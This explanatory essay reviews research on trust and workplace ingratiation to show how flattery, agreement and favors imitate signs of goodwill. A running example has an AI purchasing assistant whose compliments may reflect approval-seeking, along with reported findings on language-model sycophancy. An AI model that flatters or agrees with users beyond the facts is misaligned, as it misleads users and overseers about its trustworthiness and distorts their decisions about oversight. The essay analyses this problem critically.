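# How Sycophancy and Ingratiation Imitate the Signs of Benevolence

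## What do people mean by benevolence, and what do they infer it from?

In research on trust, a party's benevolence is the extent to which another party believes it wants to do them good, apart from any gain to itself. People weigh benevolence, along with competence and honesty, when they decide how far to rely on a colleague, a doctor or a piece of software. Because people can't observe goodwill directly, they infer it from conduct such as warmth, praise and agreement, which a party with no goodwill can also produce. Employees do this when they court a boss, as do AI systems when they flatter their users.

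Suppose a purchasing department has used an AI assistant for six months. The assistant compares bids, drafts orders and answers suppliers, and a manager approves each order before it goes out. The department has kept the conversations, drafts, staff ratings and outcomes of the orders. Together these form an interaction record, and a person, committee or automated grader that judges the assistant from it is an evaluator. In this record, the assistant thanks staff for corrections, compliments their plans and nearly always ends up agreeing with them, and they thank it in return. The manager must now decide whether to let it place orders without her approval. She can check its competence against the orders, but her evidence about whether it means well toward the department is mostly thanks and agreement.

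### Trust and its three grounds

Much of the vocabulary for her problem comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being willing to take a risk is separate from taking it. A truster takes the risk only when her trust exceeds the risk she sees in the situation, so the same amount of trust might be enough for an order of printer paper but not for a three-year contract.

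Three beliefs about the other party contribute to this willingness. Ability is competence in a given domain, and it does not carry over to other domains, so a good analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do good to this particular truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Mayer and colleagues point out in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* had already based a speaker's credibility on intelligence, character and goodwill toward the listener.

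A person can hold one of these beliefs strongly and another weakly. A manager of doubtful integrity may be devoted to one employee and find resources for her at everyone else's expense. She then has good evidence of the manager's benevolence toward her, but some reason to wonder how long it will last. Similarly, a well-meaning mentor who does not understand the company's politics can ruin an employee's career.

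The clause about profit is the most important part of the definition of benevolence. Mayer and colleagues illustrate it with a mentor who wants to help a protégé although nothing requires it and no outside reward follows. If the company paid the mentor a bonus for every protégé who won promotion, the mentor's advice and introductions might stay the same, but they would no longer show benevolence. The definition concerns a motive, but a record contains only behavior, and the same behavior can fit more than one motive.

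Mayer and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they separated trust from cooperation and predictability. People can cooperate with someone they distrust if controls would punish deceit, or if that person's motives happen to produce the behavior they want. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. Mayer and colleagues also argue that strong controls can keep trust from developing, because people may attribute good conduct to the controls. The purchasing assistant did all six months of its work under a sign-off rule. That record supports a prediction about the next six months under the same rule, but the manager is considering removing the rule.

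The profit clause can mislead users when they apply it to software. An assistant's pleasant manner may exist because it earned approval while developers were shaping the system. Approval then plays the same role as the mentor's bonus, whether or not the system wants anything. But because an assistant draws no salary and hopes for no promotion, a user may rule out self-interest and conclude that the manner comes from kindness.

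### Why benevolence counts for more later on

Proposition 3 of the 1995 model is that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the truster has meaningful information about benevolence. Proposition 4 is that the effect of perceived benevolence on trust grows as the relationship develops. The reasoning is that a newcomer can learn about a supervisor's integrity from third parties or by watching from a distance. Benevolence is an attitude toward the truster in particular, so it shows only in dealings between the two.

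Mayer and colleagues had no data of their own and offered both propositions for others to test, but both fit the purchasing case well. On the first day the manager has only the vendor's reputation and other customers' reports to go on. By the sixth month she also has hundreds of exchanges involving her own staff. If Proposition 4 is right, any impression of goodwill those exchanges left weighs more in her decision than such an impression would have on the first day.

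Proposition 4 does not imply that the impression becomes more accurate with time. Mayer and colleagues note that a truster may have to be vulnerable first to see how the other party handles the vulnerability. The evidence improves over time when there are diagnostic episodes, in which pleasing the evaluator and serving the evaluator's interests require different behavior. Such an episode would arise if a department head were fond of the supplier with the worst bid. Half a year of routine orders may include very few of these episodes, in which case the weight given to benevolence grows faster than the evidence for it.

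### How researchers measure it

Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, turned the model into a questionnaire. They surveyed employees of a small plastics manufacturer in the American Midwest three times over 14 months. To measure benevolence, they asked employees how strongly they agreed or disagreed, on a five-point scale, with five statements. These included "Top management is very concerned about my welfare" and statements that management "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me" and "will go out of its way to help me." The average answer was near the middle of the scale, at 2.92 in the second survey and 3.16 in the third.

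Separate items measured trust itself. One measured whether the employee would be comfortable giving top management a critical task without being able to monitor it, which is very close to the purchasing manager's question. Mayer and Davis also cite their earlier work with Schoorman in veterinary clinics, where trust in a staff member contributed to a veterinarian's willingness to delegate risky tasks such as anesthesia.

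All five benevolence items require employees to judge what management cares about, intends or would do. None covers a specific thing management did. The scale therefore measures a belief, and an employee fooled by a charming boss could give the same answers as one helped by a devoted boss.

In the plastics firm, beliefs about benevolence overlapped heavily with beliefs about integrity. Scores for the two correlated at .69 in one survey and .78 in the next, and correcting for the imperfect reliability of the scales raises those figures to roughly .82 and .88. Mayer and Davis found that a statistical model with separate factors for ability, benevolence, integrity and trust fitted the answers better than a model with one general factor. However, they did not report a model that merged only benevolence and integrity, which would have been a harder test of whether the two are distinct.

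*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, a meta-analysis of 132 samples from work settings by Colquitt, Scott and LePine, provides better evidence that benevolence matters in its own right. They describe ability as the "can-do" part of trustworthiness, and benevolence and integrity as the "will-do" part. Benevolence correlated with trust at .63 after correction for measurement error. With the other beliefs and the truster's general readiness to trust held constant, its standardized path to trust was .26, compared with .39 for ability and .15 for integrity. Trust in turn correlated at .42 with risk taking, which included delegating an important task and choosing not to monitor, both of which the manager is considering.

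The people in those samples were judging other people. The 1995 model applies to any identifiable party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and an AI system may be perceived this way without having volition. Researchers have applied the model to AI systems anyway. *Ties of Trust* (2025) describes adaptations to computer vision and recommender systems that separate users' beliefs about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity from their willingness to rely on it.

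The distinctions hold up less well there. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item trust scale that drew on the 1995 model and found a correlation of .966 between the benevolence and integrity factors, so respondents gave almost no sign of judging the two separately. Each factor was more closely tied to the other than to its own items, and the study therefore dropped the three-part version. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found more of a difference when they tested an assistant built into an online platform. Participants who saw the assistant as more humanlike also rated it as more benevolent, after controlling for how intelligent they thought it was, but humanlikeness had no reliable link with integrity or ability. Mao and colleagues measured these judgments at the same time, so seeing the assistant as humanlike may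 have led participants to believe in its goodwill, or the reverse. Some experiments avoid the problem by using a combined score called moral trust, which covers belief in a party's goodwill, sincerity and integrity, as distinct from its competence.

### Warmth as a judgment of intent

Social psychologists studying prejudice arrived at much the same judgment. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues proposed the stereotype content model, in which people place social groups on two dimensions, warmth and competence, and perceived warmth depends on whether a group seems to be a competitor. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick extended the two dimensions to individuals in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*. Warmth is whether someone seems to intend good or ill, and competence is whether they seem able to act on that intention.

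Fiske and colleagues include sincerity, trustworthiness and morality in the model's warmth dimension, along with friendliness and helpfulness. More than a decade later, Fiske (2018), in *Stereotype Content*, still described the dimension as trustworthiness and friendliness together. Grouping a pleasant manner with an honest intention is a fair description of how people form impressions, but a poor basis for telling the two apart.

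People make this judgment quickly and rely on it heavily. In one experiment that Fiske and colleagues review, participants saw faces for a tenth of a second. Of the traits they judged, trustworthiness was the one on which their judgments most closely matched those made without a time limit. The experiment did not test whether the faces belonged to trustworthy people. In another study, of 200 trait terms, warmth had a weight of .58 in overall evaluations and competence had a weight of .42.

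The same review finds that people treat warm behavior as weak evidence of character, because a person can control it and social situations call for it. They give unfriendly behavior much more weight because they attribute it to disposition. Someone who stays within a narrow band of decent, sociable behavior therefore keeps the presumption of warmth until a lapse destroys it. An assistant that is never short with anyone in hundreds of exchanges keeps that presumption, even though a manager might be expected to give its pleasantries little weight.

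### The cues and why people rely on them

A benevolence cue is an observable behavior from which people infer goodwill. It is evidence of goodwill to the degree that those who have goodwill show it more often than those who don't. Among people, they often do, mainly because the behavior takes time or attention, or requires giving up some pride or the chance to get one's own way.

- Warmth, in the everyday sense of friendliness and patience, is tiring to keep up toward somebody one dislikes. Most people let it slip sooner or later.
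- Praise for a piece of work suggests that someone looked at it with care. Rivals have reason to keep quiet about its merits.
- Agreement points to shared aims, and a person who shares another's aims will tend to further them even while pursuing his own. Mayer and colleagues make this link directly: an employee who sees that a new supervisor has attitudes and preferences like her own will also see more benevolence in that supervisor.
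- Deference means giving way to another's wishes or leaving the decision to them. Anyone out to exploit a colleague would rather hold on to control, so handing it over looks like good faith.
- Favors are probably the best evidence of the five. They cost the giver most, and they leave the other person better off whatever the motive was.

Most of these sacrifices are smaller or absent when the party is a language model. It does not lose patience when asked the same question for the fortieth time, and a compliment takes about as many words as a criticism. People reading the record still habitually treat the cues as signs of sacrifice.

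### Names for behavior that pleases

The broadest term is impression management, the process by which people control the impressions others form of them (Leary and Kowalski, 1990). Examples include a surgeon trying to look calm and a negotiator trying to look tough. Ingratiation is the form that aims at being liked, usually by a particular person and often by one who controls rewards. Its familiar tactics are compliments, conformity of opinion and favors, so three of the five cues above can also be ingratiation tactics. An ingratiator may still feel goodwill, as when an employee flatters a boss she is fond of. Ingratiation tends to raise the ratings people receive at work. Mayer and Davis allowed for something like this when they measured how accurate employees thought their performance reviews were. If an employee agreed that being liked by the supervisor mattered to the review, that answer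 lowered the accuracy score.

The word "sycophancy" was first applied to people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects dictionary definitions, which repeatedly describe it as insincere or servile praise of the powerful to gain some advantage. In research on AI systems, the word means a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant. This definition doesn't require insincerity or the pursuit of an advantage, though readers sometimes still assume both. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that the term still implies an intention to gain human approval. It also notes that the field lacks a systematic definition of sycophancy and mostly tests for it without human participants.

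The boundary between helpfulness and sycophancy is also open to dispute. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment (roughly, fitting in with the user) and epistemic integrity (keeping to what is true). On that view, a friendly tone is a defect only when it makes the response less accurate. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) stresses that agreement and praise can occur separately. A model can endorse a plan without praising it, or praise the planner while rejecting the plan. Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, as distinct from agreement with a factual claim. Much of it is implicit, as when a model accepts the user's framing of a quarrel without question.

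Approval-seeking is behavior shaped by what earns approval, whether or not it is intentional. The term covers a schemer who wants a promotion, an employee who has fallen into the habit of nodding because people responded well to it, and a language model whose developers rewarded the answers that people liked. It lets the purchasing manager ask what produced her assistant's compliments without first settling whether the assistant has motives. If approval shaped the assistant's manner, the staff's thanks are partly a product of that manner, and she cannot count them as independent evidence of its goodwill.

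## How much does ingratiation improve the way people at work are judged?

Psychologists have studied ingratiation at work for more than fifty years. On average, employees who flatter their bosses get slightly better performance ratings than those who don't, and their bosses like them noticeably more. Much like the purchasing manager, these bosses judge others partly by how they and their staff have been treated. But most of the studies measured liking or performance ratings, and a boss can like an employee without believing that the employee wishes her well.

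### The tactics and the cues they produce

The social psychologist Edward E. Jones described the subject in his 1964 book *Ingratiation*. *Ingratiation as a political tactic* (Appelbaum and Hughes, 1998) lists four common tactics: praising the other person, conforming to their opinions, doing them favors and presenting oneself attractively. *The battle of sexes* (Rai) reprints Kumar and Beyerlein's 1991 questionnaire, which asks employees how often they use such tactics. The table pairs some of the questionnaire's items with the four tactics and with the sign of benevolence that a supervisor would see.

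| Tactic | What an employee might do | Benevolence cue |
|---|---|---|
| Praising the other person | Compliment the supervisor on an achievement, however trivial it seems | Praise |
| Conforming to opinions | Show enthusiasm for the supervisor's new idea without liking it | Agreement |
| Doing favors | Do things for the supervisor that show "selfless generosity" | Favors |
| Presenting oneself attractively | Let the supervisor know that other people like him | Warmth |

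Deference has no row of its own because several tactics produce it. For example, an employee who asks his boss for advice on a subject she feels clever about is both praising her and deferring to her.

The item about favors is the most relevant to judging benevolence, because it describes an employee who is trying to look selfless. A supervisor who sees only the favor can't tell whether his generosity is real.

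Skilled ingratiators agree on the issues that matter to the other person and disagree on minor ones, which makes their agreement look independent, according to JoVE, a publisher of educational videos. The 1991 questionnaire includes an item on this habit. A few small disagreements are therefore weak evidence that someone is saying what they think. Flattery works better when it is specific and praises something the other person wants approval for but isn't fully confident about.

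Most researchers treat self-promotion as a separate tactic from ingratiation because self-promoters aim to look competent. They call self-promotion self-focused and ingratiation other-focused. The distinction matters when a supervisor can check an employee's claims against months of work.

### How a compliment affects a performance rating

A compliment to the boss is no evidence of how good an employee's work is, so it isn't obvious why it should improve his rating. The usual explanation is that it makes the boss like him and see him as similar to herself, and that this affects how she judges his work.

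Wayne and Ferris (1990) tested part of this explanation in a laboratory experiment and a field study. In the experiment, 96 undergraduates supervised a subordinate who used either a lot of impression management or little, and whose work was good, average or poor. According to Rai's summary, tactics aimed at the supervisor made her like the subordinate more, and that liking improved their working relationship. Researchers call this relationship leader-member exchange, and at its best it involves strong mutual influence and obligation.

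In a later study, *Effects of Impression Management on Performance Ratings*, Wayne and Liden (1995) measured employees' tactics, and their supervisors' liking and sense of similarity, six weeks after each pair began working together. They collected performance ratings at six months. The tactics had a significant indirect effect on the ratings, consistent with a model in which tactics affect ratings through liking and similarity. Because the ratings came months later, they can't have caused the early liking. The study is weaker evidence that the tactics caused it, since Wayne and Liden measured both at the same time, and an employee may be more attentive to a boss who already likes him. The 1990 experiment is better evidence on that point because the researchers, not the subordinate, decided how much impression management took place.

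Wayne, Liden, Graf and Ferris reported a similar pattern in 1997. According to *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings* (Peck and Levashina, 2017), other-focused tactics made managers like their subordinates more and see them as more similar to themselves, and higher ratings followed. Employees who openly offered their supervisor something in exchange for a favorable outcome did worse, according to *Upward Influence Tactics and their Effects on Job Performance Ratings*. A trade can help the supervisor as much as a favor would, but she can see what the employee wants in return.

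Of the two steps in this explanation, similarity is more closely connected to benevolence. Rai cites a 1972 experiment by Johnson and Johnson in which people expected someone who agreed with them to help them reach their goals. This expectation is close to a belief in the other person's goodwill. An employee who pretends to share someone's opinions benefits from it without sharing that person's goals.

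*Upward Influence Tactics and their Effects on Job Performance Ratings* describes one account in which supervisors turn the behavior they notice into an overall impression of someone as likable or competent, then draw on that impression in later decisions. By the time a supervisor fills in a rating form, she may have forgotten the flattery but still think of the person as a good employee.

According to Rai, an early experiment in *Ingratiation and the Use of Power* (Kipnis and Vanderveer, 1971) found that an ingratiating subordinate got performance ratings about as high as those of high performers. Later studies suggest that the average effect is much smaller, so this result is probably not typical.

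Evidence on promotions is more mixed. *Upward Influence Tactics and their Effects on Job Performance Ratings* cites several studies in which ingratiating employees were judged to have more potential for promotion. Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk* (2010) describes research by Ithai Stern and James Westphal, which found that corporate leaders who used subtle flattery and opinion conformity were more likely to win board seats at other firms. But Appelbaum and Hughes report that some studies found ingratiation had little or no effect on rewards. One likely reason is that promotions and pay rises depend on budgets, vacancies and other people's decisions, whereas a supervisor controls the ratings she gives.

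### The size of the effect

Gordon's (1996) meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly larger one on liking. This difference makes sense because a supervisor can check her rating of an employee against his work, but has no comparable outside check on how much she likes him. The effects depended on which tactic people used, how transparent it was, and whether they aimed it at a superior, a peer or a subordinate.

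The next table shows correlations from later meta-analyses. The figures for Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) and for Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009) are the ones Peck and Levashina report.

| Meta-analysis | Behavior | Judgment | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation | Ratings and career outcomes, laboratory studies | .33 |
| Higgins and colleagues | Ingratiation | Ratings and career outcomes, field studies | .21 |
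| Barrick and colleagues | All impression management | Interview ratings | .47 |
| Barrick and colleagues | All impression management | Job performance ratings | .15 |
| Peck and Levashina | Other-focused tactics | Interview ratings | .17 |
| Peck and Levashina | Other-focused tactics | Job performance ratings | .25 |
| Peck and Levashina | Self-focused tactics | Interview ratings | .24 |
| Peck and Levashina | Self-focused tactics | Job performance ratings | .18 (not significant) |

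The correlation of .25 between other-focused tactics and job performance fits the purchasing case best. If both ingratiation and ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 employees who ingratiate more than the median would get an above-median rating, compared with about 42 of every 100 who ingratiate less. Ingratiation would account for only about 6 percent of the variation in ratings.

An effect of this size matters more when rewards go only to the best-rated employees. On the same assumptions, an employee whose ingratiation is one standard deviation above average has about a 14 percent chance of a rating in the top tenth, compared with about 6 percent for an employee one standard deviation below average.

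The estimate is less certain than its narrow confidence interval of .23 to .28 suggests. It combines only four samples, with 4,113 people, about nine-tenths of whom apparently came from one sample. In the other three, where the tactics were aimed at the supervisor who gave the rating, the raw correlation was .15, or .28 after correcting for unreliable measurement.

Peck and Levashina also define other-focused tactics broadly enough to include bargaining and appeals to higher authority. Other research links both to lower ratings, so .25 may understate the effect of flattery, agreement and favors alone.

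The correlation may also overstate how much impression management distorts ratings. Peck and Levashina define impression management to include authentic as well as deceptive behavior, so some of the employees behind the correlation may have been helpful, and helpful people may also do better work. Charm is part of some jobs, such as waiting tables, and a supervisor who gives credit for it there is not making a mistake. Peck and Levashina leave open whether a rating that reflects these tactics is contaminated or accurate.

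Laboratory studies can answer that objection by holding the quality of the work constant, but their participants don't have to work with the person they rate, and they may assume that anything the experimenter shows them is relevant. Real interviewers are accountable for whom they hire. These differences could explain why Higgins and colleagues found a larger effect in the laboratory. But for other-focused tactics in interviews, Peck and Levashina found a smaller correlation in the laboratory (.15) than in the field (.20).

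Who does the rating also matters. In the interview studies that Peck and Levashina pooled, impression management of all kinds correlated at .27 with ratings by the person it was aimed at. For ratings by an observer, the correlation was .11 and not statistically significant. Peck and Levashina suggest that employers who regard impression management as contamination could have one person ask the questions and another do the rating. In the purchasing department, the staff who rated the assistant were the people it complimented. The manager is more like an observer when she reads the conversations herself, but she loses that advantage if she relies on the staff's ratings.

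Across three studies in laboratories and workplaces, Koopman, Matta and colleagues (2015) found that ingratiation did not improve the relationship with the supervisor for employees who were already popular. These employees may have had little left to gain.

Some much larger correlations deserve less weight because the same person reported both measures. Rai asked 164 executives at a large organization in eastern India about their own ingratiation and the quality of their relationship with their supervisor, and found a correlation of .56 between the two. Executives who get on well with their supervisor may say agreeable things to them more often, and may also remember doing so more readily. The study has no ratings from the supervisors, so it can't show how they judged the executives.

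### Whether the effect wears off

Bolino, Klotz and Daniels (2014), in *The Impact of Impression Management Over Time*, predicted that a supervisor who has worked with someone for months would see through flattery, or at least have better evidence to judge by. They based this prediction on a theory of how working relationships develop. Under this theory, a supervisor at first knows little about a new employee and looks for any information, so his tactics influence her opinion. Later she can judge him by his track record, and eventually her opinion settles and becomes hard to change.

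In one laboratory study, 86 business students each supervised a new subordinate for two hours. The subordinate, who was working for the researchers, entered transactions in an accounting worksheet over five rounds and used the same type of tactic throughout. The researchers fixed the quality of his work, so it could not explain any difference in ratings. Supervisors liked the ingratiating subordinate more than one who used no tactics, and this difference held steady over the five rounds. Contrary to the prediction, his advantage in performance ratings grew as he repeated the tactic. In another group, the subordinate's apologies raised ratings at first and then lost their effect.

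This comparison involved only 34 supervisors, who had little chance to get tired of the man in two hours and no stake in the quality of his bookkeeping. But they reviewed his work after every round, so the experiment does show that seeing more of someone's work doesn't automatically correct the effect of his flattery.

Bolino and colleagues then surveyed newly hired servers and their supervisors at two restaurants, first within about two weeks of hiring and again eight weeks later. The correlation between ingratiation and liking was .34 in the first survey and −.05 in the second. Ingratiation had almost no correlation with performance ratings either time. The drop in the correlation with liking looks like the fading they expected, but it was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Only 20 employees had complete ratings in both surveys, and with so few people, a correlation of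 .34 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly .7.

The larger body of studies provides weak evidence of a difference between kinds of tactics. In Peck and Levashina's results, self-promotion correlated more strongly with ratings in interviews than on the job, while ingratiation correlated more strongly with ratings on the job. Bolino and colleagues quote an explanation from Jones and Pittman that fits the result for self-promotion, which is that claims of competence are "tested against the data of performance" over time. An employee's work will eventually show whether he is as good at accounting as he claims, but a normal working week doesn't test his admiration for the boss in the same way.

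That comparison is tentative because the confidence interval for self-promotion on the job runs from −.04 to .39, which includes every other correlation in the table except the .47 for interviews. But if the explanation is right, six months of purchasing orders would correct a false impression of the assistant's ability much more than one of its benevolence.

### What this implies about perceived benevolence

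Bolino and colleagues note that much of the research concerns how likable and effective employees seem to their supervisors. Mayer and Davis's benevolence items measure beliefs about goodwill, which differ from both of these judgments.

*Upward Influence Tactics and their Effects on Job Performance Ratings* examined seven tactics, including ingratiation, self-promotion and reasoned argument, in 389 supervisor-subordinate pairs. Two kinds of mutual respect helped to explain the association between several of the tactics and supervisors' ratings. Appraisal respect is regard for a person's merit or standing, and recognition respect is acceptance of that person as an equal who deserves fair treatment.

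They also helped explain which employees got flexible working arrangements. A supervisor who lets someone choose when and where to work usually gives up some ability to watch him, so this outcome is closer to the decision about the purchasing assistant than a performance rating is. However, the findings cover several tactics together, and a supervisor can respect a subordinate without believing that the subordinate wishes them well.

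The same paper cites a study by Su (2010) as evidence that employees who use upward influence tactics can gain more trust from their managers. This is more direct evidence about trust, but it doesn't separate perceived benevolence from other reasons for trusting someone. The tactics studied in this field include reasoned argument, and a manager may trust an employee who argues well because the employee seems competent.

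Ingratiation probably raises perceived benevolence more than it raises performance ratings. It affects liking more than it affects those ratings, and Fiske and colleagues found that people tend to group friendliness with trustworthiness. It also creates a sense of similarity, which Mayer and colleagues connect directly to benevolence. And routine work may offer few situations that reveal whether someone is actually benevolent and so could correct the impression.

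There is also good reason to expect the opposite. A supervisor who recognizes flattery as an attempt to get something has evidence of a selfish motive. Gordon's finding that transparency changes the effect of ingratiation suggests that this recognition matters. The supervisor might still like the employee, because compliments are pleasant even when the motive is obvious. She could enjoy his company and rate his work generously, yet still not let him sign checks without her.

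## How do evaluators decide whether kindness is sincere?

A supervisor who enjoys an employee's compliments but won't let him sign checks has decided that he is flattering her for his own benefit. She can't tell this from the compliments alone. In her encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Roos Vonk gives the example of someone who helps a friend study for an exam. The help is ingratiation if he hopes to borrow the friend's car afterward and ordinary kindness if he doesn't, though the friend learns the same amount either way. Evaluators therefore have to look at the circumstances, such as what the helper stands to gain and how he treats people who can do nothing for him.

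### Two names for the same extra effort

Organizational citizenship behavior is helpful conduct that goes beyond an employee's formal job description, such as staying late to finish a sick colleague's work. Employers don't directly reward it, so researchers long assumed it came from a good attitude or a generous disposition. But an employee may also know that staying late makes him look good to his boss.

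Eastman's 1994 experiment, *In the Eyes of the Beholder*, examined how supervisors label this kind of effort. Eastman counted terms such as "apple polisher" in a supervisor's explanation as labels of ingratiation, and phrases such as "will go the extra mile" as labels of citizenship. Supervisors treated employees they saw as good citizens more generously than those they saw as ingratiators. What an employee gets for extra effort therefore depends partly on the motive the supervisor attributes to him, which may not be his actual motive.

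Mark Bolino, who later ran the bookkeeping experiment with Klotz and Daniels, developed the point in a 1999 paper, *Citizenship and Impression Management*. He contrasted "good soldiers", who help out of loyalty or to repay fair treatment, with "good actors", who help because it improves their image. He expected actors to prefer tasks that the boss values and can see, and to do more of them shortly before a performance review. He also expected their help to benefit the group less, since some of their effort goes into getting noticed. The paper was theoretical, and Bolino allowed that one person could have both motives.

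*Associations of organizational justice and ingratiation with Organizational Citizenship Behavior* tested two motives for doing extra work, using 529 questionnaires from managers, colleagues and employees. Ingratiation represented the wish to look good, and a belief that the organization was fair represented the wish to repay it. Both were positively associated with citizenship behavior, so a supervisor who knows only how much extra work someone does can't tell which motive is behind it.

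A supervisor who knows an employee well might be able to guess whether his kindness is sincere. *Supervisor attribution of subordinates' organizational citizenship behavior motives* compared supervisors' views of their subordinates' motives with the subordinates' own accounts at seven large organizations in Macau. The researchers surveyed 500 groups, each made up of an employee, a supervisor and a co-worker, and the final sample included 176 of them. Supervisors judged altruistic motives more accurately than egoistic ones, and they gave higher citizenship ratings when they thought the motives were altruistic.

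This could mean that employees are good at hiding selfish motives. But the study measured supervisors' accuracy by comparing their judgments with what employees said about themselves. An employee who hides his ambition at work may also understate it on a questionnaire, so some of the supervisors' apparent mistakes may have been correct.

### The ingratiator's dilemma

Jones, whose 1964 book described the tactics of ingratiation, considered it a kind of cheating. He defined it as behavior "illicitly designed to influence a particular other" (quoted in Asadullah, Haider and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of ingratiation on supervisor satisfaction through helping behavior*). He also described what psychologists call the ingratiator's dilemma. The more a person depends on someone, the more he gains if she likes him, but the more suspicious his friendliness looks. A man has little to gain from flattering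 a stranger on a bus, who would probably believe him, but much to gain from flattering the boss who sets his pay, and she knows it.

Vonk's entry says that onlookers easily recognize flattery of a superior because the flatterer's dependence on that person alerts them to a possible ulterior motive.

The dilemma also affects the evaluator, because praise from people who depend on her is weaker evidence of goodwill. Suppose half of a supervisor's staff wish her well, the other half don't care about her, and 80 percent of the well-wishers praise her work. If nobody needed anything from her, perhaps 40 percent of the indifferent half would also praise it out of politeness, and someone who praised it would have a 67 percent chance of being a well-wisher.

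If she controls their bonuses and 75 percent of the indifferent half praise her, the chance falls to 52 percent, barely above the 50 percent she started with. Praise would be evidence against an employee's goodwill only if indifferent people praised her more often than well-wishers did. Even if 90 percent of the indifferent employees praised her, the chance would fall only to 47 percent.

When a bonus is at stake, a supervisor discounts praise equally from every employee, including those who mean it. A sincere employee can't make his compliments more convincing by being more sincere, because the supervisor sees only the compliments and the bonus.

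People seem to discount kindness toward superiors, roughly as the arithmetic implies they should. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates*, Vonk (1999) asked 129 participants to judge 20 behaviors directed at either a superior or a subordinate. Participants evaluated likeable behaviors more moderately when the recipient was a superior.

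Evaluators may not need to think for long before doubting that kindness is sincere. In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) had participants read sentences such as "John volunteered to help paint his boss' house", which can imply that John is helpful or that he is ingratiating. Participants then did a relearning task, which tests whether people learn a trait word more easily if they have already inferred that trait. The results suggest that people can suspect an ulterior motive spontaneously.

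### How an ingratiator gives himself away

Employees' kindness to a supervisor is open to suspicion because they depend on the supervisor, but this is true of nearly everyone who has a job. An obvious way for the supervisor to tell employees apart is to look at how they treat people below them. An employee can't expect a raise from an intern, so ambition is less likely to explain kindness to her.

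In the first two of five experiments reported in *The slime effect*, Vonk (1998) found that participants judged a person who was likeable toward superiors and dislikeable toward subordinates as extremely dislikeable and "slimy". In the third, likeable behavior toward superiors was enough to make participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behavior toward subordinates then confirmed the suspicion. Participants gave the person very little credit for his friendly behavior because his unfriendly behavior changed how they interpreted it.

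In the fourth experiment, participants mistakenly thought a person had been more likeable toward his superiors, when his behavior was unrelated to the status of the people he was dealing with. In the fifth, participants noticed the pattern of "licking upward-kicking downward" spontaneously, however much time they had to process the information. An employee who is equally friendly to everyone could therefore get a reputation for sycophancy because his colleagues expect it.

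The slime effect also bears only indirectly on benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues define as goodwill toward a particular truster. A man who is rude to interns and charming to his boss may still be devoted to his boss. His rudeness is good evidence that he isn't kind in general, and it may be evidence about his integrity. It also makes self-interest a more plausible reason for his charm, but it is weaker evidence that he would act against his boss's interests.

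Too much ingratiation can also reveal that someone is insincere. Bolino and colleagues cite Gordon's meta-analysis as finding that people who overuse it tend to make a bad impression. In their own laboratory study, two hours of compliments evidently weren't too much, since the flatterer kept his advantage.

### How a skilled ingratiator hides it

Some employees can flatter a boss for years without anyone calling it flattery. Organizational researchers attribute this partly to political skill, which Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018) describe as an ability to understand other people at work and use that knowledge to influence them, for personal or organizational ends. Its four dimensions are social astuteness, interpersonal influence, networking ability and apparent sincerity. Apparent sincerity is skill at seeming sincere, which both sincere and insincere people can have.

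*The moderating role of subordinate political skill on supervisors' impressions* (Treadway, Ferris and colleagues, 2007) tested whether political skill hides ingratiation. The researchers compared how much ingratiation employees of two retail service organizations reported using with how much their supervisors noticed. Supervisors were less likely to perceive an employee's ingratiation as an attempt to manipulate when the employee had high political skill.

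The more ingratiation supervisors noticed in a subordinate, the lower they rated him on interpersonal facilitation, which covers cooperative and considerate behavior toward others at work. This rating is closer to perceived benevolence than an overall performance rating is, so the result supports the idea that people lower their estimate of someone's goodwill when they recognize an attempt to please them. It doesn't establish which came first, because a supervisor who already finds someone inconsiderate may be quicker to interpret his compliments as flattery.

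*Ingratiation in the Workplace* found a similar pattern among 228 pairs of supervisors and subordinates in Chinese firms. Supervisors were less likely to notice ingratiation by politically skilled subordinates, but supervisors who had high political skill themselves were likely to notice it. Detection therefore depends on the evaluator's skill as well as the subordinate's.

How well flattery works also depends on skill. *The impact of political skill on impression management effectiveness* (2007) found that politically skilled employees got better ratings from their supervisors than less skilled ones when both used a lot of impression management, but worse ratings when both used little.

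According to Business Psychology, a website that summarizes research for practitioners, Treadway thinks that looking sincere is the most important part of successful ingratiation and that people can get better at it. The site advises readers to mean their compliments or look as if they do. If people can learn to look sincere, a sincere manner is poor evidence of sincerity, especially in those who have practiced most.

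Supervisors who learn from experience can be misled, because the ingratiators they catch are disproportionately unskilled. A supervisor doesn't notice the flattery that works on her, so she may come to think that flattery is always awkward and obvious. She will then feel most confident about the people whose manner she has least reason to trust.

### Why the flattered person is less suspicious

The recipient of a compliment is usually in the worst position to judge its sincerity. Researchers can measure this by comparing people who receive flattery with people who watch someone else receive the same flattery. Vonk's entry reports that observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while its targets, who are less suspicious, like the ingratiator and become more inclined to do him favors.

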